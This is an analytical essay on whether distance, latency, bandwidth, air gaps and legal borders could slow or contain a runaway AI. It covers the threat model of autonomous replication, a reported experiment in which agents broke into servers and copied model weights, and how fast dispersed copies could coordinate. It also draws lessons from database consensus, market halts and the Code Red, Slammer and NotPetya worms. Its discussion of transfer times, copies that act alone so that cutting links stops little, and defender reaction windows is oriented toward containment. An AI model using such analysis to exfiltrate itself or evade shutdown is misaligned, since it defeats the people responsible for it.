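# Distance, latency, bandwidth, air gaps and borders as brakes on runaway AI

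## What could slow a runaway AI: five kinds of friction

A runaway AI is an AI system that keeps acting, spreading or gaining resources against the wishes of the people responsible for it, whether it began on its own or a person released it. Researchers use several terms for related ideas. The testing organisation METR introduced "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023 and used it again in its *Rogue replication threat model* (2024). The term covers the abilities a runaway AI would need: acquiring and managing resources, evading shutdown and adapting to new problems. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses a broader term, "loss of control", for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*.

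A runaway AI would still be software running on machines in buildings. Its data would travel through cables at a finite speed, and many of those cables cross between national jurisdictions. Whether these facts would slow or contain it, and for how long, depends on the details. "Friction" here means any physical, technical or legal fact that makes an action slower, more expensive or easier to notice.

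### What would have to move

A trained language model consists mainly of its weights, a file of learned numbers that often runs from tens of gigabytes to terabytes. The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips and runs it, which engineers call inference. For large models, the chips are usually graphics processors (GPUs) with a lot of memory. Some companies keep their weights private and let customers use the model only over the internet. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download.

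An agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps. The software inspects the model's output, calls whatever tool the output specifies, and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output (Chris Rohlf, *AI Replication*, 2024).

An agent can reach a distant machine in two ways. It can stay where it is and send commands, which may total a few kilobytes. Or it can copy itself there, which requires moving its weights and supporting software and finding chips there that can run them. A brake that barely slows the commands may greatly hinder the copying.

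### The five frictions

Distance delays messages because no signal can travel faster than light. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive, however small the message, and round-trip time is the time for a message to go out and an answer to return.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. It differs from latency, though people often confuse the two. A van full of hard drives has very high bandwidth but also very high latency. Operators can lower bandwidth on purpose, for example with an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time.

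Computing hardware is also spread across many places and owners, so an AI that needs a lot of computing power has to find enough of it in one spot or make scattered machines work together. In a comment under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online discussion of machine speed, one reader predicts that escaped models without large pools of specialised chips would run so slowly "as to be effectively dead". Whether that is true depends on how small a useful model can get. Dispersal also makes the system harder to switch off, since anyone trying to do so has to reach every site.

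An air gap means that a system has no network connection to the outside. Data can cross the gap only by other means, such as a person carrying a USB drive.

Legal borders work differently from the other kinds of friction. Data ordinarily crosses them without stopping, but a court order doesn't automatically take effect in another country, so an investigator who wants a server seized abroad needs the help of the authorities there.

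### How long a signal takes

Light travels more slowly in glass than in a vacuum, by a factor called the refractive index. TeleGeography's *The speed of light never changes except when it does* gives about 1.467 as a good estimate for optical fibre, which reduces the speed of light from 300,000 km per second to a little over 200,000. Brodsky (2025), in *It's Time To Learn About Latency*, puts the speed in fibre at roughly 203,000 km per second and offers the rule of thumb that every 1,000 km of cable adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip.

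The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away along the surface. At 200,000 km per second, a signal takes 100 milliseconds to get there, so the round trip takes at least 200 milliseconds.

Real networks are slower. Land cables follow railways, roads and pipelines, as Brodsky explains, and submarine cables bend around fishing grounds and earthquake zones. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* (2018) compared measured round trips in the United States with the time light would need to travel the length of the fibre, and only 11% were within 25% of that minimum. Microsoft's *Azure network latency* lists median round trips between its cloud regions for June 2025. The round trip between southern England and Virginia took 79 milliseconds, against a straight-line minimum of about 59. The round trip between New Zealand and northern South Africa took 393 milliseconds, roughly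 three times the minimum for the 12,200 km between Auckland and Johannesburg.

Slow routes on Earth take somewhat under half a second per exchange. This delay adds up for a program that has to trade thousands of messages in strict order, but it is negligible for an agent that sends a command and waits for the result.

### How long a file takes

For a large file, bandwidth matters far more than distance. The time is roughly

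transfer time ≈ file size ÷ bandwidth + a few round trips.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents copied a 119 GB open-weight model from server to server. At eight bits to the byte, the file holds 952 billion bits. Sending it takes about 16 minutes over a link of 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 2.6 hours at 100 megabits per second. Ten round trips to the far side of the world would add two seconds.

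| Link speed | 119 GB | 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 2.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 1.6 minutes | 13 minutes |

These are best cases. They assume that nobody else is using the link and that the disks at both ends keep up.

Latency can also reduce the bandwidth that a transfer actually gets. Many file transfers use TCP, a protocol in which the receiving machine confirms the data that has arrived. The receiver also announces how much unconfirmed data it will accept, an amount called the window. Once the sender has sent a full window it must wait for a confirmation, and the confirmation takes a round trip. One connection can thus carry at most one window of data per round trip:

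maximum throughput = window ÷ round-trip time.

*TCP Extensions for High Performance* (Borman, Braden and colleagues, 2014) explains that the original TCP format limited the window to 64 KiB (65,536 bytes). With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, that limits a connection to 2.6 megabits per second, however fast the cable. At that rate, the 119 GB file would take more than four days to copy, so distance did slow bulk copying under the old limit.

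The window, which is the amount of data a sender can have in transit before it must wait for an acknowledgment, mostly no longer limits speed over long distances. Borman and colleagues specify an option that lets two machines agree on windows of up to 1 GiB, which would allow about 43 gigabits per second with a 200-millisecond round trip. Filling a 1-gigabit link over that distance needs a window of only 25 MB. A sender can also open several connections at once, each with its own window. Lost packets can still have what Borman and colleagues call a "catastrophic effect on throughput" on long, fast routes. The usual remedy is selective acknowledgment, in which the receiver reports exactly which pieces it has so that the sender can repeat the missing ones. A badly configured machine may still transfer data slowly over a long route, but a defender can't count on the other side's machine being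 badly configured.

### Two opposed starting positions

Rohlf thinks people who fear self-replicating AI overlook the basics of computing and economics. He argues that to copy itself, a model must first get computing power, storage and memory, or the money to rent them, and that large models need particular GPUs.

An agent could earn money legitimately by writing, programming or reporting software bugs, and a single bug reward can reach tens of thousands of dollars. Crime pays better, with Rohlf putting the average ransom paid to hackers in 2024 at about $5 million. It also attracts police and security researchers, although he doubts that the threat of arrest would deter software ("There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers"). The agent could also avoid paying for computers by breaking into other people's. Rohlf sees the main obstacle here, because attackers usually need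 to study a system closely before they can exploit it reliably, and an agent can't study remote machines that way. He worries more about an agent breaking out of its own sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which its operators run it, because that is the one system it can examine directly. Even there, he regards the isolation methods as well understood, and he rates the likelihood of autonomous replication as "extremely low in the short to medium term".

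The economic argument is too weak to support the conclusion. Rohlf himself expects that an agent could earn more than enough from honest odd jobs to keep running and replicate, though not enough to pay for training new models. His conclusion therefore depends mostly on security, where he relied on the fact that no model in October 2024 could find and exploit software flaws in real time. That had changed by May 2026, when The Guardian's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) described a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models were finding and exploiting. The agents of Air and colleagues also broke into the (deliberately weak) servers to which they copied the model. Rohlf's point about hardware has held up better, since a large model can't use a stolen password to run on a machine that has no suitable GPU.

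The opposite position starts from the limits of human oversight, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines as people monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. All of this takes time. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) argues that highly autonomous systems typically run faster than humans can react, which makes real-time monitoring impossible, and that people who watch a reliable system for long stop paying attention anyway. Keeping a person formally in charge doesn't solve this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites military officers who approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, long enough for a signal to make a hundred round trips to the far side of the Earth, without examining how the system had reached it.

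Some writers expect the gap to become far larger. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware, even on assumptions that favour the brain. Nick Bostrom used the same factor in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that to such a mind a dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet (quoted in Milan, *On the potential of superfast minds*, 2024). These are estimates of what hardware might allow, not measurements of a working model.

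But the faster a mind runs, the longer every delay seems to it, as the LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* points out. Someone thinking 10,000 times faster than a human would experience a 200-millisecond round trip as 33 minutes, and the 16-minute file transfer as 110 days. At a million times human speed, the transfer would seem to last 30 years. The post concludes that very fast minds would be hard to keep unified over long distances and would diverge, much as human cultures did before the telegraph.

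Commenters under the post replied that an AI could simply wait, which seems right for containment. A sixteen-minute delay gives defenders only sixteen minutes, however long it feels to the AI. The delay could matter if scattered copies had to agree before acting, but copies that can each work alone don't need to agree.

### Four questions for every case

Rohlf's argument concerns whether a runaway AI could get the resources to spread, while the argument from speed concerns whether anyone could step in before it did. Both could be correct, and neither settles how much a given friction is worth. Four questions help with that:

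1. Does the friction slow the system? A narrow link turns minutes of copying into hours, but the copy still arrives.
2. Does it cap the system's size? If only so many reachable machines can run the model, growth stops there, however fast it was at the start.
3. Does it contain the system, so that some places stay out of reach for as long as the barrier holds?
4. Does it expose the system? A transfer of 119 GB from a machine that normally sends very little is something a network operator can notice.

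In each case it also matters whether the friction slows the defenders more than the AI, as borders and dispersed hardware might. Rohlf expected AI to help defenders significantly and attackers only marginally. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued jointly by the heads of the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, is less optimistic. It says that AI will improve defence over time, but that it also "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". *Human-controllable AI* suggests adding friction deliberately, by reducing the speed or scope of an AI system's decisions until human supervisors can keep up. How much delay is enough depends on how quickly people respond. A 1-gigabit link is slow enough if an alarm goes off when the 119 GB transfer begins and an engineer can cut the connection within ten minutes,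 but even a link a tenth as fast is too fast if nobody looks at the alarm until the next morning.

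## Databases and stock exchanges: what latency costs machines that must agree or react

Latency hardly slows a single agent, but it matters more when machines on different continents must agree before any of them acts, or when machines compete to be first. Database engineers have worked on the first problem for decades, and stock exchanges have had to deal with the second.

### Why agreement takes a round trip

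Suppose five computers each hold a copy of the same record. If every copy accepted changes without consulting the others, two customers could make contradictory changes at the same moment and the copies would no longer match. Computer scientists use the word consensus for getting all the copies to settle on a single sequence of changes. Paxos, a method devised by Leslie Lamport, normally works like this:

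1. One copy acts as the leader, and every request for a change goes to it.
2. The leader records the change and sends it to the other copies.
3. Each copy that receives the change records it and replies.
4. Once a majority of the copies, counting the leader, have recorded the change, it is final.

Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so a later majority always includes a copy that recorded the earlier decision. Two conflicting decisions therefore can't both pass.

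The leader can't know that the others have recorded a change until their replies arrive, which takes a round trip. In a group of n copies it needs replies from n/2 others (rounded down), so it waits for the nearest ones:

decision time ≥ round trip from the leader to the (n/2)th nearest copy.

With five copies, the leader waits only for the two nearest to reply, so the other two can be on the far side of the world without slowing anything. A customer far from the leader also has to wait for a round trip to it. Latency doesn't limit how many changes can be under way at once, though. The leader can send a thousand without waiting for replies to the first, as long as none depends on the outcome of another.

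### When the cable breaks

In 2000 Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured that no web service can guarantee three desirable properties together. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it in 2002, and the result became the CAP theorem, after the initials of the three properties:

- Consistency: a read that starts after a write has finished returns the new value or a later one, as if there were only one copy.
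- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance: the service keeps its guarantees even when the network loses any number of messages between machines.

Suppose sites in Frankfurt and Singapore both store the balance of an account containing €100, and the cable between them fails. A customer in Frankfurt withdraws €100, and since the service must stay available, Frankfurt pays out and records a balance of zero. A minute later the customer's business partner asks Singapore for the balance. Singapore has received no message about the withdrawal, so its records are the same as if it had never happened. It can either answer €100, which is wrong, or refuse to answer until the cable works again, which keeps the books correct but makes the service unavailable. A better program can't avoid this choice, because news of the withdrawal can't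 reach Singapore while the cable is down.

Giving the machines timers doesn't remove the dilemma, as Gilbert and Lynch also proved, but it allows a compromise. A machine can assume after a fixed wait that a message is lost, answer with old data, and catch up within a set time once the network recovers. A dispersed AI would have the same options. A copy cut off from the others can stop, or it can act on old information. (Decoupled DiLoCo, a method for training one model in distant data centres, has to deal with the same trade-off.)

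### What Google and Microsoft pay for agreement

*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes the original design of Google's database for keeping data consistent across data centres worldwide. The database's copies vote on changes using the Paxos protocol. Spanner also stamps each change with a time that must reflect the true order of events. Because no two clocks agree perfectly, it waits out the uncertainty before reporting a change as final. Google used GPS receivers and atomic clocks to keep that uncertainty at about 4 milliseconds most of the time.

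With data centres less than a millisecond apart, the vote took about 9 milliseconds and the wait for the clocks about 5, or 14 in total. Google's advertising system, F1, kept three of its five copies on the east coast of the United States and two on the west. Its changes took 72 milliseconds on average when they involved one site and 103 when they involved several. Factors other than distance also caused delay. The times varied widely, which Corbett and colleagues attribute to transactions waiting for one another to release the same data. Adding participants also slowed transactions. In a separate test, a transaction took 17 milliseconds with one participating group of copies and 150 with two hundred.

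Google avoids long-distance votes in databases that span continents. Google Cloud currently offers two standard Spanner configurations that cover three continents, and both keep every voting copy in the United States. Voting regions are generally less than a thousand miles apart. The copies in Belgium, the Netherlands and Taiwan only serve reads. Google recommends that users far from the leader accept data at least 15 seconds old if they want fast reads.

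Microsoft does let copies on different continents agree on every write, and it publishes the price. In its database Azure Cosmos DB, a write normally takes less than 10 milliseconds. If all regions must agree on it, the figure is

write time = 2 × round trip between the two farthest regions + 10 milliseconds,

a value that 99% of writes should meet. Microsoft's network statistics put the round trip between Virginia and the Netherlands at about 85 milliseconds, which gives a write time of roughly 180. Between Virginia and Singapore the round trip is 223 milliseconds and the write would take about 456, but Microsoft blocks this setting by default for regions more than 8,000 km apart. Customers who choose weaker agreement get their speed back and accept that the failure of a region may cost them several minutes of recent changes.

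### How the delays compare with a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are often about as long as a short word. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, timed coding agents on scientific tasks with five models. The models wrote 70 to 127 tokens per second, so one token took 8 to 14 milliseconds, about as long as a Spanner write between neighbouring data centres. The agents completed 3.6 to 7.2 full steps a minute, or one every 8 to 17 seconds. In each step, the model writes a command and software carries it out.

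A 200-millisecond round trip therefore takes as long as generating 14 to 25 tokens, but only 1 to 2.5% as long as a step. More capable models don't necessarily complete steps faster, because they may work longer before they answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reports on its page *Anthropic* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, takes about four minutes to produce the first token of an answer and 42 minutes to finish a test task.

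Researchers disagree about what takes up most of an agent's time. Wiedmann and colleagues found that running tools took 54 to 73% of it, whereas *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71 to 98% to the model. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, since Wiedmann's agents were running scientific code. Waiting for other people's computers can also take far longer than the signals need to travel there and back. In a web research test described in *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, half of the tool calls finished within 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

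### Ten copies on three continents

An AI agent might have four copies running in Virginia, three in the Netherlands and three in Singapore, each taking ten seconds per action. If the copies share a goal but act independently, each completes 360 actions an hour and the group completes 3,600.

If every copy must register its next action with a majority, six of the ten, before acting, no two copies will do the same thing. A leader in Virginia has three other copies beside it and needs two more replies, which arrive from the Netherlands after 85 milliseconds. A copy in Singapore must first reach the leader, which adds 223 milliseconds, for a total of 308. The ten copies still complete about 3,540 actions an hour, less than 2% fewer than without registration.

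Stricter forms of agreement reduce output far more. Suppose five other copies must each judge every proposal by running the model on it for 4.5 seconds, about what the larger models in Wiedmann's tests needed per step. Each copy spends 22.5 seconds reviewing for every ten seconds of its own work, and output falls to about 1,100 actions. If each action depends on the result of the one before, the group completes about 350. It would complete 360 if all ten copies were in the same room, so almost none of that loss comes from distance.

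| How the ten copies work | Actions per hour | If the links between continents fail |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 3,600 | All ten continue |
| Each registers its action with a majority | about 3,540 | All ten stop |
| Five others judge each action | about 1,100 | All ten stop |
| The group takes one action at a time | about 350 | All ten stop |

The last column matters more for containment. If the continents are cut off from each other, no group has six members, so copies that need a majority can do nothing. Cutting off only Singapore would stop three copies and leave seven working. Removing the leader gains very little time. When Corbett and colleagues shut down without warning the data centre that held all of Spanner's leaders, reads fell almost to zero, but the remaining machines had elected new leaders after about ten seconds. If the copies never wait for one another, cutting the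 links only stops them from exchanging information.

### Markets, where microseconds decide who trades

When two orders compete for the same shares on a stock exchange, the one that arrives first usually gets them. A lead of a few microseconds (millionths of a second) is worth money, however short both journeys are, so trading firms pay to place their computers in the same building as the exchange's.

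The flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how far automated trading can go before people understand what is happening. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructs the events. At 2:32 pm an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

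At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, some to a cent, but most had recovered by about 3 pm. US prosecutors later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

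IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending them through 38 miles (61 km) of coiled optical fibre. The delay guards against fast traders who see a share price change on another exchange and rush to trade at the old price on IEX before its computers have updated it. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without the added delay, so its computers can react first. The delay only has to be longer than that update takes, so it can be too short for a person to decide anything or for a language model to generate a twentieth of a token.

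Trading halts serve a different purpose, which is to give people time to find out whether a price makes sense. In 2010, a market-wide halt required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index. The index fell about 9%, so no market-wide halt began. Under rules that regulators have since tightened, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 stops US share trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the afternoon, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Fifteen minutes is enough for people to check the news and telephone clients. Market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020. Trading in a single share normally stops for five minutes if the share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds.

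At the pace Wiedmann and colleagues measured, an agent could take between 54 and 108 steps in those 15 minutes. A halt gives people time only because it stops the machines too, which the exchange can do because every order passes through its computers. Halts can still backfire. On 24 August 2015 US markets had more than 1,200 automatic pauses in single shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can similarly stop the model while its staff investigate, but nobody has such central control over copies running independently on stolen machines in several countries.

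### Could a dispersed AI act as one?

The LessWrong post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* predicted that very fast minds would drift apart over long distances. Today's agents are too slow for latency alone to cause this. The longest exchange in the ten-copy example takes 0.3 seconds, while a step takes 8 to 17 seconds. Agents, including the tools they use, would have to become roughly 30 to 50 times faster before agreement took as long as a step.

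The claim is stronger for a single model too large for any one site. Suppose such a model were split between Virginia, the Netherlands and Singapore, and every token required one trip around all three. The trip takes about 235 milliseconds, so a model that would otherwise write 70 tokens a second would write about four. The writing in a typical step would take more than a minute instead of 4.5 seconds. The operator could keep the chips busy by running many conversations at once, but each conversation would be just as slow. An AI with enough hardware at each site to run a complete copy avoids the problem.

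The best reply to the claim is that a dispersed AI hardly needs to act as one. Its copies could divide the work in advance, act alone, and exchange updates whenever a link is open. They would need consensus only for things they can't safely do twice, such as spending money from a shared account.

One weakness of that reply is that identical copies don't reliably behave alike. In 42% of the configurations Wiedmann and colleagues tested, an agent run five times with the same instructions finished the task in some runs but not in others. Copies working from a common plan would therefore duplicate work, contradict each other and sometimes expose each other to defenders. Frequent messages could correct some of this with little delay, but defenders might notice each one. Copies that stay silent avoid that risk and are harder to stop by cutting cables, but they have to accept the mistakes.

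## Code Red, Slammer and NotPetya: how fast worms crossed the internet

Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, are a real example of software whose copies spread without waiting for one another. Robert Morris released the first harmful worm to spread widely in November 1988, a 99-line program that infected several thousand computers. Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and NotPetya (2017) did far more damage, and different obstacles slowed each one. David Moore, a researcher at the University of California, San Diego, co-wrote the main studies of Code Red and Slammer.

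### The logistic model

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, describe a worm's spread with an equation that epidemiologists use for infections from which nobody recovers:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

The symbols mean the following:

- t is time.
- N is the number of vulnerable machines on the internet.
- i is the fraction of those machines that the worm has infected by time t, so 1 − i is the fraction it hasn't reached.
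- r is the number of addresses each infected machine tries per second. Each try is a probe.
- β is the contact rate, meaning the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine reaches per second.

The internet's older addressing system has 2³² addresses, about 4.3 billion. If the worm picks addresses at random, a probe reaches a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³², so

β = r × N / 2³².

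The equation multiplies i by 1 − i because a new infection needs an infected machine to send the probe and an uninfected one to receive it. Its solution is an S-shaped curve,

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T))),

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines have the worm.

The doubling time follows from the early part of the curve. At the start i is tiny, so 1 − i is almost 1 and the equation becomes di/dt ≈ β × i. That is exponential growth, i(t) ≈ i(0) × e^(βt). The number of infected machines has doubled when e^(βt) = 2, which gives

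doubling time = ln 2 / β ≈ 0.69 / β.

The worm's growth slows later because more and more of its probes hit machines it has already infected. If there are N vulnerable machines and the initial growth rate is β, the worm takes about (ln N + 2.2) / β to spread from one machine to 90% of them.

The model does not include distance. The chance that a random probe goes to another continent equals that continent's share of the addresses, and latency matters only if it reduces r.

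### Code Red: waiting for replies

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, but many server owners hadn't installed it when the fast-spreading version appeared on 19 July. CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement group, counted more than 359,000 infected computers in under 14 hours. At its peak, the worm infected over 2,000 machines a minute. About 43% of its victims were in the United States and 11% in Korea. It stopped spreading at midnight UTC, as its author had programmed it to.

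In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted the worm's victims by monitoring a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the total. Infected machines looked for new victims by probing addresses at random. Each sent about 11 probes a second, so on average one of its probes reached the block every 23 seconds and revealed that the machine was infected.

Code Red sent 11 probes a second, which is very few for a computer. It ran about 100 threads, which are parts of a program that work side by side. Each thread tried to connect to one address and couldn't try the next until it got an answer or the attempt timed out. With 100 threads sending 11 probes a second in total, each probe took about nine seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, therefore describe Code Red as latency-limited.

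The worm probably spent most of the nine seconds waiting for answers from addresses where no machine was listening. Distance mattered less, because a round trip to the far side of the Earth takes a few tenths of a second.

With 11 probes a second and 359,000 vulnerable machines, the formula gives β = 3.3 per hour and a doubling time of about 13 minutes. The real outbreak was slower, and Moore and colleagues fitted a curve to it with a rate of 1.6 per hour, or a doubling time of 26 minutes. One likely reason is that many vulnerable machines were switched off at any given moment. During the worm's second outbreak in August, the number of active infected machines rose sharply around 8 am local time and fell as people went home.

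Repairs took far longer than infection. In the last week of July, the share of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. It did return, and by midnight it was spreading from about 275,000 addresses. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned.

Moore and colleagues conclude that physical and geographical boundaries are "meaningless" against such an attack. That seems right for the infection itself, but borders, or at least languages, slowed the repairs more. In their survey, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom by 14 August and 13% of those in China. The researchers call for better warnings in non-English-speaking countries.

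### Slammer: filling the cable

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A patch had existed for about six months. The worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, which could infect a vulnerable machine without any reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

A link of 100 megabits per second can carry about 31,000 of Slammer's 404-byte packets every second. The highest rate that Moore and colleagues observed directly was 26,000 packets per second. The average early in the outbreak was about 4,000, more than 300 times Code Red's rate.

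*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports a doubling time of 8.5 seconds for Slammer and about 37 minutes for Code Red. Many later accounts repeat these numbers, but the numbers don't fit the logistic model. Moore and colleagues estimate that each infected machine initially infected seven others per minute, and they equate this with doubling every 8.5 seconds. Sixty seconds divided by seven is about 8.5, but this is 1/β, the average time a machine needs to find its next victim. Doubling takes only 0.69 times as long, because the new victims start infecting others too. If the rate of seven per minute is right, Slammer doubled about every 5.9 seconds. The 37 minutes for Code Red seems to come from the same error, since it is 1/β for a rate of 1.6 per hour. A later simulation study, quoted by Granneman in *The math behind Flash Worms*, calls the 8.5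 seconds a "time constant", the correct name for 1/β.

| | Code Red (2001) | Slammer (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | about 4 kilobytes | 404 bytes |
| Probes per infected machine | 11 per second | about 4,000 per second |
| What limited the probes | waiting for replies | bandwidth |
| Doubling time as published | 37 minutes | 8.5 seconds |
| Doubling time from the model | 26 minutes | 5.9 seconds |
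| Infected machines | 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Time to spread | under 14 hours | over 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes |

Slammer's own traffic soon slowed its spread. Every copy sent packets as fast as it could, and copies at the same site shared one internet connection, so a new infection added little once that connection was full. Some networks collapsed under the load and dropped off the internet. After about three minutes the worldwide total levelled off at a little over 55 million probes per second. If 75,000 machines were sending them, each sent about 730 a second, less than a fifth of the early average.

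This congestion didn't save many machines. At its initial rate, Slammer would have spread from one machine to 90% of 75,000 in about two minutes. It took up to ten, so the clogged links gave defenders at most eight more minutes. The congestion also caused most of the damage. Slammer carried no code for deleting or stealing anything, but its traffic knocked out cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle.

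Administrators reacted quickly by human standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's packets, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few other programs needed. But the worm had long since infected almost every machine it could, so the filters relieved the networks without limiting the spread. Moore and colleagues say that a better-designed worm might have stopped sending after ten minutes and lain dormant on 75,000 machines. Investigators would then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected computers.

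A worm that already had a list of its targets could spread even faster. The study that Granneman quotes simulated this case with measured internet latencies and found that a single-packet worm could make most of its infections in well under a second. Latency would then be the limit on its speed, but defenders would need automatic equipment to make use of such a short delay.

### How fast a quarantine must act

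Moore and colleagues used simulations to test what it would take to contain a worm. Their standard case resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes per second. They ran each case at least 100 times and reported the number of infections that 95% of runs stayed below after 24 hours, because a worm whose first few probes happen to find vulnerable machines spreads much faster than average.

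They compared a blacklist, which blocks all traffic from machines known to have the worm, with a content filter, which blocks any traffic containing the worm, whichever machine sends it. Even if every machine on the internet took part, a blacklist had to list each infected machine within 20 minutes to hold the worm to 1% of its potential victims. A content filter could achieve the same result if it started up to two hours after the outbreak.

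The 20 minutes is the average time an infected machine in the model takes to find a target. With 360,000 targets among 4.3 billion addresses, it needs about 11,900 probes, which it sends at 10 a second. The outbreak dies out only if the blacklist cuts off the average machine before it infects another. A content filter can act later because one description of the worm stops all its copies, but it would lose this advantage against a worm that changed its form with every copy.

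Defenders have less time to react to faster worms. At 100 probes per second, holding infections to 10% required a reaction within 3 minutes with the blacklist or 18 minutes with the filter. At 1,000 probes per second, the filter had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer potential victims than Code Red but probed so fast that its early growth corresponds to about 1,400 probes per second in this setting. A filter would have had to work everywhere in less than 2 minutes, but in practice administrators took about an hour.

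Coverage turned out to matter as much as speed. Moore and colleagues placed the filters on a map of the real internet and gave them two hours to react to the Code Red-like worm:

- When three quarters of all customer networks filtered their own traffic, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines.
- When the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected less than 5%.

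Filters work better at a few large providers than at thousands of customers because most traffic between other networks passes through those providers. The 100 best-connected providers cover 99.7% of the routes between networks, but a worm sending 100 probes per second still spread along the remaining 0.3%. Filters at those providers couldn't keep infections below 18%, even with a reaction time of under a second.

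Another proposal was to limit, before any outbreak, how many new contacts each machine could make per second. Moore and colleagues write that this could make a worm up to ten times slower if everyone adopted it, without disturbing most ordinary traffic. Growth would still be exponential, but Code Red infections would double about every four hours instead of every 26 minutes. That could give people enough time to respond, if someone was monitoring for outbreaks.

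### NotPetya: from Odessa to everywhere

Code Red and Slammer found victims by trying random addresses. In June 2017, NotPetya instead arrived through updates to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* describes as the standard choice for firms doing business in Ukraine. Attackers had gained control of the program's update system. *NotPetya Cyber Attack*, a teaching case from Columbia University's school of international affairs, describes the worm as an act of cyberwarfare attributed to Russia and meant to punish Ukraine.

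The damage spread beyond Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk used M.E.Doc in an office in Odessa, which was connected to the company's private worldwide network. Adam Banks, who led Maersk's response, is quoted in Computer Weekly as saying that an administrator with wide powers had logged on to the M.E.Doc server the day before. The worm stole the login details left behind and could then enter machines all over the company. Within seven minutes, according to Banks, it had infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers, at which point it "basically ran out of things to infect".

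Going from one machine to 62,000 takes about 16 doublings, so in seven minutes the number of infected machines must have doubled every 26 seconds on average. Nobody measured this the way Moore's group measured Slammer, and the accounts differ slightly. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US Firms*, Andy Powell, Maersk's head of information security, also gave seven minutes, but for "most of the damage", and counted 49,000 laptops. Even if the spread took an hour, people had little chance to step in. Banks ordered the whole network shut down, which took six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). In the Copenhagen headquarters, eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

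Borders made no difference inside Maersk, because its offices in many countries shared one network and trusted the same administrator accounts. The kind of software on each machine limited NotPetya instead. It destroyed Windows systems but did not damage Maersk's Linux servers, mainframes or central storage, so these machines don't count toward N in the logistic model.

### The server that was switched off

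The worst loss was Active Directory, the database that controls who may log on to a company's Windows computers and what each person may do. Maersk kept many synchronised copies, which would have protected the data if one building had burned down, but every copy was online, and NotPetya destroyed the main systems and the backups together. "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with," Powell said.

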